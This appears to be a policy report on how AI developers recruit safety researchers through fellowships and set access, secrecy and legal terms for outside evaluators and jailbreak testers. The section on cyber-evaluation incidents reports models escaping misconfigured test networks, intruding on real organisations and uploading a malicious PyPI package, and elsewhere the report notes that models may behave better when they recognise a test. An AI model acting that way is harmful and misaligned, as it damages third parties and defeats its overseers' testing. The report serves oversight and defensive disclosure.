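A fellowship is similar to a work sample test, but it gives people time to learn the work before anyone judges them. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs that people learn after they start. A physicist who has never trained a language model would fail a test of training one, but might be very good at it by the third month.

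The closest equivalent in the older research is the job tryout, in which an employer hires people and keeps those who do well. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, estimated how much the US government would lose each year by replacing ability tests for entry-level jobs with other selection methods. Tryouts led to the smallest loss, $3.12 billion, and choosing by age led to the largest, $15.89 billion. These amounts are out of date because they were calculated using a validity of 0.53 for ability tests, which Sackett and colleagues now put at 0.23.

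A simple model suggests why a long trial could beat an interview, and also what limits it. Suppose that a share $a$ of the variation in how a fellow's week goes reflects ability, a share $p$ reflects luck with the project and mentor, and a share $w$ is that week's chance events. After $k$ weeks spread over $m$ projects, the correlation between average results and ability is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{a + p/m + w/k}}$$

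With shares of 20%, 20% and 60%, one week gives a correlation of 0.45 and 17 weeks on one project give 0.68. Extending that project would never raise the correlation above 0.71, because more weeks don't cancel out a bad project. Splitting the same 17 weeks between two projects with different mentors gives 0.77. The shares are invented, but a developer that uses a fellowship to choose staff should worry about how much luck in the project affects a fellow's results. If it can't run two projects, it can at least ask a researcher who isn't the mentor to assess the work.

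### Anthropic's fellows

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in December 2024, it wrote that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. In the previous year it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of which had appeared at leading conferences. The six-month pilot was for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career technical professionals.

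The fellowship now lasts four months. Applicants need no PhD, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, but Rumage (2026) reports in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that relevant work experience improves an applicant's chances. Anthropic first screens applicants with ordinary hiring methods, namely reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, and then uses the fellowship as a further trial.

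The programme also covers more subjects than it used to. According to Rumage, fellows now join one of five streams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, or economics and policy. Some of this work has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the programme's value as a safety measure depends partly on how many fellows are in each stream.

In Anthropic's four-month fellowship, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. This is sensible for newcomers, who would otherwise spend much of that time looking for a good question. But it makes the fellowship a way of finding people more than ideas. A developer that hopes for research its staff wouldn't have thought of should let some fellows bring their own questions.

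### Did the results get worse?

Anthropic gives better figures for its first cohort than for the programme as a whole:

| | First cohort | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Research output | Over 80% produced papers | Over 65% of all fellows have published work |
| Hiring | Anthropic hired over 40% | Anthropic hired over 35% of fellows from past cohorts |

The difference in hiring rates could easily be chance. If the first cohort had 12 people, five hires would be 42%, and a group that small is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 15% to 72%. The number of hires has certainly grown, since 35% of 150 people who have finished would be more than 50.

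The research figures are harder to compare, because a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. The 65% figure also seems to include fellows who haven't finished. If 40 of 200 fellows were still in their fellowships and hadn't published, 130 published fellows would be 65% of the total but 81% of those who had finished.

However, Anthropic's job descriptions hint at a real decline. In one for the cohorts of May and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows "in our previous cohorts" had produced papers. The version in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* applies the same figure to "one of our earlier cohorts". The most likely reason for the edit is that a later cohort fell short of 80%. Fellows now have four months, while the first fellows had six, and some newer streams may be less suited to papers. A programme that grows from about a dozen people to 200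 may also have to accept weaker candidates or give each fellow less mentoring, but the published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

### What a hire costs

Under the terms published in mid-2026, American fellows still received $3,850 a week. Canadian fellows received C$4,300, and British fellows received £2,310, about a fifth less than the American rate at $1.34 to the pound. Anthropic refers applicants for the January 2027 cohort to the job description for the rate.

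| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stipend, 17 weeks at $3,850 | $65,450 |
| Computing, four months at $15,000 | $60,000 |
| One fellow | About $125,000 |
| One eventual hire, if 35% join | About $360,000 |
| One eventual hire, with five hours a week of a mentor's time at $150 an hour | About $395,000 |
| One fellow who publishes, at 65% | About $193,000 |

These totals leave out benefits, office space and the time spent selecting fellows. They may also overstate spending on computing, since $15,000 a month is a budget and some fellows won't use all of it.

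A recruitment cost of $360,000 per hire is high. If Anthropic would have hired a third of these people through ordinary applications anyway, each additional hire cost about $540,000.

Anthropic also gets research for this money. The cost per publishing fellow is close to $200,000, the average size of OpenAI's Superalignment grants. If Anthropic values what such a fellow publishes as highly as OpenAI valued one of those grants, the research alone is worth the spending and the hires are free. The cost per paper will be somewhat higher, because fellows sometimes share a paper.

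For people who already have the skills, a structured interview and a short paid task should work nearly as well as a fellowship, at a small fraction of the cost. A fellowship is worth the money mainly for people changing fields, whom a developer would otherwise reject or never hear from.

### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI set up a very similar fellowship in 2026. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, the same rates as Anthropic's. The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so the stipend and computing would cost up to about $156,000 per fellow.

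OpenAI (2026) sought fellows to work on topics such as safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents and "high-severity misuse domains". Fellows have OpenAI mentors and should produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the fellowship. They can work remotely or at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. OpenAI gives them API credits but no access to its internal systems.

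That restriction protects the company's secrets, but much safety work at a developer depends on unreleased models and internal tools, and fellows can't show a talent for that work without access to them. Anthropic's fellows also work mostly with open models and public interfaces, with exceptions such as the automated-researcher study's experiment on an early version of Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's eligibility rules may have more effect on how varied its recruits are. According to Exame, applicants from abroad initially needed one of a few student or exchange visas that permit work, although OpenAI offered to consider other cases individually. Mid-career professionals abroad, such as grid engineers in Brazil, are unlikely to hold student visas.

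The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after *The New Yorker* described how the company had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and a programme with an application form, a host and a budget must have taken more than a few hours to prepare. OpenAI promised applicants an answer by 25 July, but it doesn't appear to have announced who the fellows are or how many it chose.

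### Contests as a first filter

Contests can also help developers find candidates. OpenAI said this was one aim of its Preparedness Challenge, though no hire from it is known. The AI Alignment Prize made one student more widely known.

A contest is cheap compared with a fellowship. The challenge's ten prizes had a face value of $250,000, about the cost of two Anthropic fellows, and OpenAI got to see work from hundreds of people. The contest could also reach people who would never send a CV to an AI company. But a winning entry shows someone at their best on a question that suited them, and is little evidence of whether they can work with colleagues or stay with a problem when it stops being fun. It is also harder now than in 2023 to tell how much of a short written entry is the entrant's own thinking, because an AI model can draft a polished one in minutes.

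The natural design is to use the contest to choose whom to evaluate more closely. A developer could invite ten promising entrants, including a few who didn't win, to a two-week paid project that ends with a structured interview. Paying all ten at the rate of Anthropic's stipend would cost $77,000, plus computing. The project should be on a different subject from the contest entry, so the developer can see whether the first result was luck.

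### The search for a head of preparedness

In late December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that the company was hiring someone to lead its Preparedness team, one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reports that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned applicants that it would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

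Aleksander Madry had held the post earlier, until OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that July and held it for less than a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that he gave up the role some weeks before any public announcement and became an intern on a team that applies AI to health care.

After a search open to anyone in the world, OpenAI filled the vacancy in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, its closest rival. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He may well have been the right choice for OpenAI, but the hire moved a safety specialist from one developer to another without adding anyone to the industry as a whole.

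About five months later, Scandinaro had a different job. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its responsibilities to senior staff in other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

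The two sides mostly disagree about whether to call the team disbanded. Nobody disputes that separate people now handle the separate subjects, or that Scandinaro now works on the dangers of AI that improves itself. The Next Web gives arguments for both arrangements. Under the old one, a named team could say that a model had crossed a critical threshold, and people could hold the team to account afterwards. But engineers can ignore a central team's warnings, and specialists who sit with the engineers may have more influence.

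OpenAI offered a very large salary for a senior safety post and got the person it wanted, but the role changed within months. Three people in a row had held it for less than a year each. A strong candidate for such a job should ask what authority comes with it and who can take that authority away, and a developer that wants to attract such candidates should answer both questions in the advertisement.

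### Independent training programmes

Developers also recruit people trained by other organisations. MATS, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in AI alignment, security and governance, is moving to three cohorts a year. Its autumn 2026 cohort lasts ten weeks, and fellows receive $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. MATS has added a track on biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations. Excluding housing, meals and travel, each place costs about $30,000, roughly a quarter of the cost of an Anthropic fellow.

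Constellation runs its own five-month programme in Berkeley. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* states that over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 35%, because it counts jobs at any organisation, while Anthropic's counts only jobs at Anthropic. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have found such work without a fellowship.

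Independent organisations run these programmes, but the developers have some influence over what fellows learn. MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller organisations, and Constellation hosts OpenAI's fellows as well as its own. The developers contribute scarce mentoring this way. They also get an early look at the best people, and fellows learn which problems the developers think are important.

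### Do developers take too many of the best people?

Some people in the field want the most talented outsiders to join developers, while others fear that this leaves universities, governments and watchdogs with no one who can check the developers' claims.

The argument for joining an AI company is that safeguards have to work where models are built and released. An employee can test a model months before the public sees it and change how the company trains it. Fellows have already contributed, and one devised a method that became part of Anthropic's safeguards. An outsider with the same idea would have to publish it and hope a company adopted it.

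One argument against developers hiring outside researchers is that universities and governments can't compete for them. Rumage reports that some AI companies offer top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university or government can match. Researchers also lose independence when they join a developer. The developer decides what its employees work on and can reassign them, as OpenAI did with Scandinaro, whereas a government institute or a watchdog can keep studying a question that the company would like to drop. Losing one person also hurts a small organisation more than hiring that person helps a large one. If a researcher leaves a watchdog with ten researchers for a developer with 200, the watchdog loses 10% of its research staff and the developer gains 0.5%.

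Developers can give access to outsiders, as they do to the UK's AI Security Institute, so access is a weaker reason to join a developer than it first appears. But a developer can withdraw an outsider's access, and it rarely covers everything an employee sees.

There is little evidence on where people go. Anthropic's figures imply that its fellowship has supplied between 50 and 70 staff, depending on how many fellows have finished. Most of the other evidence concerns prominent individuals. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in 2024 and is now a potential mentor for Anthropic's fellows. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in 2026. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

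Robinson's case complicates the fear of a drain, since people who leave a developer can become unusually well-informed critics. But reporters are much more likely to notice a senior person leaving OpenAI than a 28-year-old turning down a government post to join Anthropic. The second kind of move, which is probably far more common, is the one that matters for this dispute.

Whether a fellowship leaves other institutions with fewer people depends mostly on where its fellows would have gone otherwise. Suppose that of 100 fellows, 35 join the developer, 40 take safety jobs elsewhere and 25 leave the field. If 14 of the 35 would otherwise have worked for a university, government or watchdog, those institutions lose 14 people. They still gain six overall if 20 of the 40 would never have entered the field without the fellowship, but lose four overall if only ten are such newcomers.

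A fellowship that recruits chip designers and epidemiologists therefore does much less harm to other institutions than one that recruits people those institutions have already made offers to. Anthropic's original focus on mid-career people from other fields makes such harm less likely. If Rumage is right that Anthropic prefers relevant experience, that preference makes it more likely.

Developers could answer much of the criticism by publishing what each cohort's fellows did before the program and where they worked a year later. They could also pay for some fellows to spend another four months at a public institute or a university. At Anthropic's rate, each stipend would cost about $65,000, so ten placements a year would cost less than two hires through the fellowship.

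## Setting access, secrecy and legal terms

Outsiders' access limits which problems they can find, and their contracts limit what they can tell the public. Developers usually set both. By autumn 2026 these terms had become the subject of a public dispute, because AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests and developers had promised to let outsiders see almost as much as their own staff do.

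### From a public account to a desk inside the company

| Access | Example | What a person can find | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Anyone with an account | Flaws that any customer could exploit | The researcher loses the account or faces a legal threat |
| Vetted testing of live safeguards | The biology bounties | Ways past the filters on a set of dangerous questions | Someone leaks the questions or a working jailbreak |
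| Early access to a model | Specialist testers and government institutes | Dangerous abilities, while the developer can still delay the release | Someone steals the access, or a test harms a third party |
| Internal evidence | Reviews of a developer's risk report | Whether documents and staff support the developer's claims | Trade secrets leak, or the developer shows only convenient evidence |
| A desk inside | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | How training, monitoring and decisions work in practice | Larger leaks, and evaluators who grow too close to the company |

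Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports terms that give OpenAI's fellows little more access than an ordinary customer has.

Early testers get more access but usually work within limits. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said that evaluators could send more requests than customers could but still faced caps such as a daily limit. If an automated search for an attack needs 100,000 attempts and a cap allows only 5,000, its failure is weak evidence that the safeguard works.

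The survey also covered whether developers keep records of what evaluators type. One developer said it would ask the evaluators' permission, and another offered to keep no records where technically possible. Evaluators have good reason to protect their methods, but without records nobody can reconstruct an incident. A developer could lock the records and open them only after an incident.

Governments arrange access separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

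Deeper access includes evidence about the company as well as the model. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In early 2026 METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

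Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues for going further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have mostly seen a model shortly before its release, but the company's own staff may have used it for months by then, and it could do serious damage in that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it otherwise would. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute, because a tester who sees only the finished model can't find out what an earlier version did inside the company.

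### Why the confidentiality agreements cover so much

OpenAI's biology testers must keep everything confidential, including their prompts and their messages with the company. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say that it exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the filters, information about the models, who else takes part, or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

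The case for secrecy is strongest before the flaw is fixed. Anyone who can copy a working jailbreak can use it, and the developer may need weeks to retrain a filter and check that the new one doesn't block harmless questions. The same method may also work on another company's model. The list of questions is an information hazard too, since it shows what experts consider worth asking.

Once the developer has announced a fix, most of that argument no longer applies, and it becomes more obvious that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking that the fix works. A tester might report a jailbreak in March, hear in April that it no longer works, and find in June that a small change of wording revives it. The tester can tell Anthropic again, but can't warn a hospital or another developer without Anthropic's consent.

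OpenAI reserves more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its policy doesn't commit it to a strict publication timeline, and in some circumstances it may tell third parties or the public without the vendor's consent. It may go public, for example, if there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. A biology jailbreak can be much more dangerous than a software bug, so testers shouldn't simply get the same freedom, but they could at least have the right to alert a named government institute in the same circumstances.

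A developer can also let an independent reviewer read material it withholds from the public. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises an outside review if it has heavily redacted the risk report on a "highly capable" model. GovAI points out that the threshold for "highly capable" is very high, and that Anthropic itself decides whether the redactions are significant.

### A deadline for silence

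Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise in software security. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and both sides agree on when to publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the company 90 days before it publishes. Without the prospect of publicity, the company would have little reason to fix the flaw quickly.

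OpenAI already follows part of this model for ordinary security flaws. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, treats the report as confidential, and asks the reporter to stay silent while it works on a fix. A researcher who agrees to stay silent still needs a date when that obligation ends, because work on a fix can go on indefinitely.

Secrecy protects the public only until somebody else finds the same flaw. Suppose that attackers spend 50 hours a week searching and find it at an average rate of once per 1,000 hours. The chance that at least one of them has found it after $t$ weeks is

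$$1-e^{-0.05t}$$

That is about 10% after two weeks, 47% after 90 days and 93% after a year. Both inputs are assumptions, though once per 1,000 hours is the upper bound that Anthropic's 2024 test supported. At these rates, it is sensible to keep a flaw secret for two weeks, but a year of secrecy mostly hides it from people who would have defended against it.

Publishing in full at the deadline would be reckless if the jailbreak still produced useful advice on weapons. For that case, the contract can require the developer to give the jailbreak to an independent institute on, say, day 90. The institute would test it and announce only whether a serious flaw remained open, so the public would learn that the developer was late without learning the method. After a fix, the person who found the flaw should get to test it again and publish a general account, such as "a method based on splitting the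 question into parts worked on all ten questions until May".

### Protection for people who test without an invitation

Many researchers use ordinary accounts, so they never sign such a contract. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that developers' terms of service discourage these researchers, who fear bans or legal action. Developers write the terms to stop misuse, but testing whether a model gives dangerous advice requires asking for it, which the terms may forbid.

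Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from bans, which can end a project even without any legal threat. Developers could let universities or another independent body decide who counts as a researcher. They considered special access programmes run by the companies a poor substitute, because the company chooses who gets in.

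A malicious user can abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be doing research. The developer can reduce this risk by asking researchers to register an account before they begin and by excluding weapons questions, which are better left to vetted testers.

A larger group followed with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It called for a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone affected. Sharing reports is especially useful for jailbreaks, because a method that works on one company's model often works on others.

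Developers have since moved some way towards these proposals, mainly by opening channels for reports. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which SecurityBrief US describes as a separate public reporting channel, excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments lists several ways to report a flaw, including a public form for security problems. The company also wants its standing bounty to become the main legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public, but only accepted participants can use it. Someone outside Anthropic's program who gets past a biology filter from an ordinary account and reports it is therefore covered by neither bounty.

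A developer that offers testers a safe harbour can promise not to sue them, but even a generous safe harbour can't stop a prosecutor from charging them or another company from suing over damage a test caused to its systems.

### When a test reaches a real company

That limit became a practical problem in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest of them in April. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the models had reached the open internet from misconfigured test environments that should have had no connection to it. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

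Some of these evaluations involved Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking abilities. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. OpenAI also released a statement, *Third-Party Cyber Evaluations Involving OpenAI Models*, about incidents in outside tests of its models, and announced new safeguards for such tests.

In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations. In March 2026, however, people stole one of METR's keys for using public models and spent a large amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information and calls both incidents near misses. The harm could have been much worse if the stolen key had given access to an unreleased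 model with few safeguards.

Using a contractor makes containment harder because the developer and the contractor may each assume that the other has sealed the network. The contract should assign that job to one named party and require the other to check it. For instance, before the model starts, the second party could run a harmless program inside the test environment that tries to reach an outside address, and the test would be called off if the program connected.

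Written instructions to attack only certain targets aren't enough. A model told to break into a practice company may treat a real one as part of the exercise if the network connects to both. The network should block access to everything that isn't on an agreed list, and someone with the power to stop the test must watch it as it runs. The earliest intrusion happened about three months before Anthropic's halt, far too long for an affected organisation to wait for a warning.

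The agreement should also settle who pays. If the developer or its contractor built the environment and it leaked, an individual tester who followed the rules shouldn't have to pay.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, saying the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for outside auditors or evaluators.

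More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations quickly set out what such a promise should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged staff, private conversations with employees, and direct contact with the board. Evaluators should keep editorial control, and redactions should protect only specific interests, such as security or customers' privacy, and go through a time-limited process. The signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to be protected from lawsuits or loss of funding if they publish something unwelcome.

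Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publishing rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

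OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms differ a good deal:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
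| What they can publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no company veto | Two reports; statements by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Results on released models only |
| Redactions | Narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

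Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR keeps the team's work separate even from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot at OpenAI and treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce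 can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

### Is it really an employee's view?

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

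The rule about staff statements sensibly guards against errors in one employee's recollection. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But some important evidence exists only in conversation. If an engineer says that a manager pressed the team to ignore a warning, there may be no document to confirm it.

Transluce's restriction worries outsiders for a different reason. Embedded evaluation is supposed to show what happens before a model's release, but the public won't see results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will see those results, which provides some oversight, though outsiders will have to trust the committee to act.

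Relations between evaluators and staff had already become tense. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is right, but either one is a reason to put in writing what employees may tell an evaluator.

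*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, one of its evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies also run a joint business group, which seems to break the Forum's condition about other commercial business.

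Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that banks get much larger teams and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

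Rough arithmetic supports him on rare problems. If six people each read 50 transcripts a day, they need almost seven weeks to read 10,000. If a dangerous behaviour appears in one transcript out of every 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Software can search far more transcripts, and evaluators can start with the ones that monitors have flagged, but then they depend on tools that may miss the same problems the company misses. Six people can do much better on questions whose answers they can find, such as whether the monitors covered every internal use of a model.

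Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that an auditor normally checks a clear claim by a settled method, and the science of losing control of AI has neither. If experts can't agree on how to measure the risk, an evaluator's private judgement is a poor substitute for evidence that other researchers can examine. This is a good reason to push for publishing the evidence as well as the conclusions, even if that means a narrower study.

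As of early December 2026, none of these embedded teams appears to have published a full assessment, and Transluce's six-week period runs into January. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what the companies promised. OpenAI's terms improve on testing a finished model from outside, but "employee-like" is not an accurate description of them.

### Terms to settle before work begins

A bounty tester needs only some of the terms below, while an evaluator who works on site needs nearly all of them. The time limits are suggestions.

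| Term | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Access | A list of the models, data, records and staff that the outsider can use, with any cap on requests. The outsider may publish which further requests the developer refused. |
| Logs | How long the developer keeps the outsider's prompts, who can read them, and whether it may train models on them. |
| Secrecy | A list of secret items, each with an end date. The hours of testing and the number of successes stay public. |
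| Fixes | A reply within three business days, a fix within 90 days, and a chance for the person who found the flaw to test the fix. |
| Weapons-related findings | No public detail. An independent institute receives any flaw still open at the deadline and announces that it exists. |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance, with a time limit for the developer's review. The outsider may state how the cuts affect the conclusions. |
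| Legal protection | No lawsuit or account ban for good-faith work within the rules. Someone outside the company decides disputes about good faith. |
| Containment | One party seals the test network and the other checks it. The network blocks every target not on the list, and either side can stop the test. |
| Accidents | Each side tells the other within 24 hours. The contract names who warns the people affected and who pays. |
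| Security | The outsider works on the developer's equipment, or with keys that expire quickly and open only one model. |
| Independence | No equity, no payment that depends on the findings, and public disclosure of other business between the two sides. |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may speak to evaluators privately about the agreed subjects without risking their jobs. |
| Disputes and early ending | A route to the board or an outside arbitrator. If the developer ends the work early, the outsider may still report what it has found, under the same redaction rules. |

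## Judging what comes in and putting it to use

An outsider's work can improve safety only once someone at the developer uses it. Suppose a payroll clerk answers a public call by describing a kind of fraud no one at the company has considered. Staff have to find her answer among several hundred, decide whether it is right and new, reply to her, and pass it to a colleague who can turn it into a test. The answer can get stuck at any of these steps without anyone noticing.

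### The flood of AI-written reports

Sorting submissions has changed more than any other step, because a sender can now have an AI model write one in minutes. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. The project, led by Daniel Stenberg, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In January 2026 it received seven reports within 16 hours, bringing the year's total to 20. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026), some of the seven described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

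Some AI-written reports were entirely made up. In his talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes one that included a flaw in a function that didn't exist, a crash that never happened, and an invented debugging session. He stopped paying for reports at the end of January, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones. He also moved reporting away from HackerOne, a bounty platform, but soon called that a mistake. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (daniel.haxx.se, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

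The reports then improved. By April, according to Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all were written with AI. About 15 or 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024. Another 30% or so were lesser bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. Some AI-assisted reports had been good even during the worst months, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* mentions more than a hundred that Stenberg knew had led to fixes.

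Stenberg credits the improvement to better tools rather than the end of the bounty, and Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* found that the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js had seen the same change. But at Bugcrowd, which runs paid bounties for OpenAI and others, submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. A year earlier, Bugcrowd said in TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* that it had seen no significant rise in such reports. Money may therefore still attract bad reports even as the best ones improve, although nobody has compared paid and unpaid programmes that are otherwise alike.

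Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring anything written with AI, as some people told him to do, would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. A safety team should likewise care whether a jailbreak works, not who or what wrote it up.

Good reports also take longer to handle than bad ones. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days, and about ten arrived each day during one week in October. At three hours each, a day's reports would take 30 hours to assess, or nearly four people working full-time. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying in May that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours. A developer can avoid overloading one person by deciding before the call opens who will help if three times the expected number of reports arrive.

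### Filters, and whom they keep out

The best filter for anything staff can reproduce is a demonstration they run themselves. AI tools can now produce a good demonstration from a prompt or two, so it no longer shows that the sender put in effort, but an invented crash will still fail when someone tries it. Senders should also write the first paragraph themselves and keep it short. Stenberg finds AI-written reports far too long, often hundreds of lines, and says the good ones begin with a brief human explanation.

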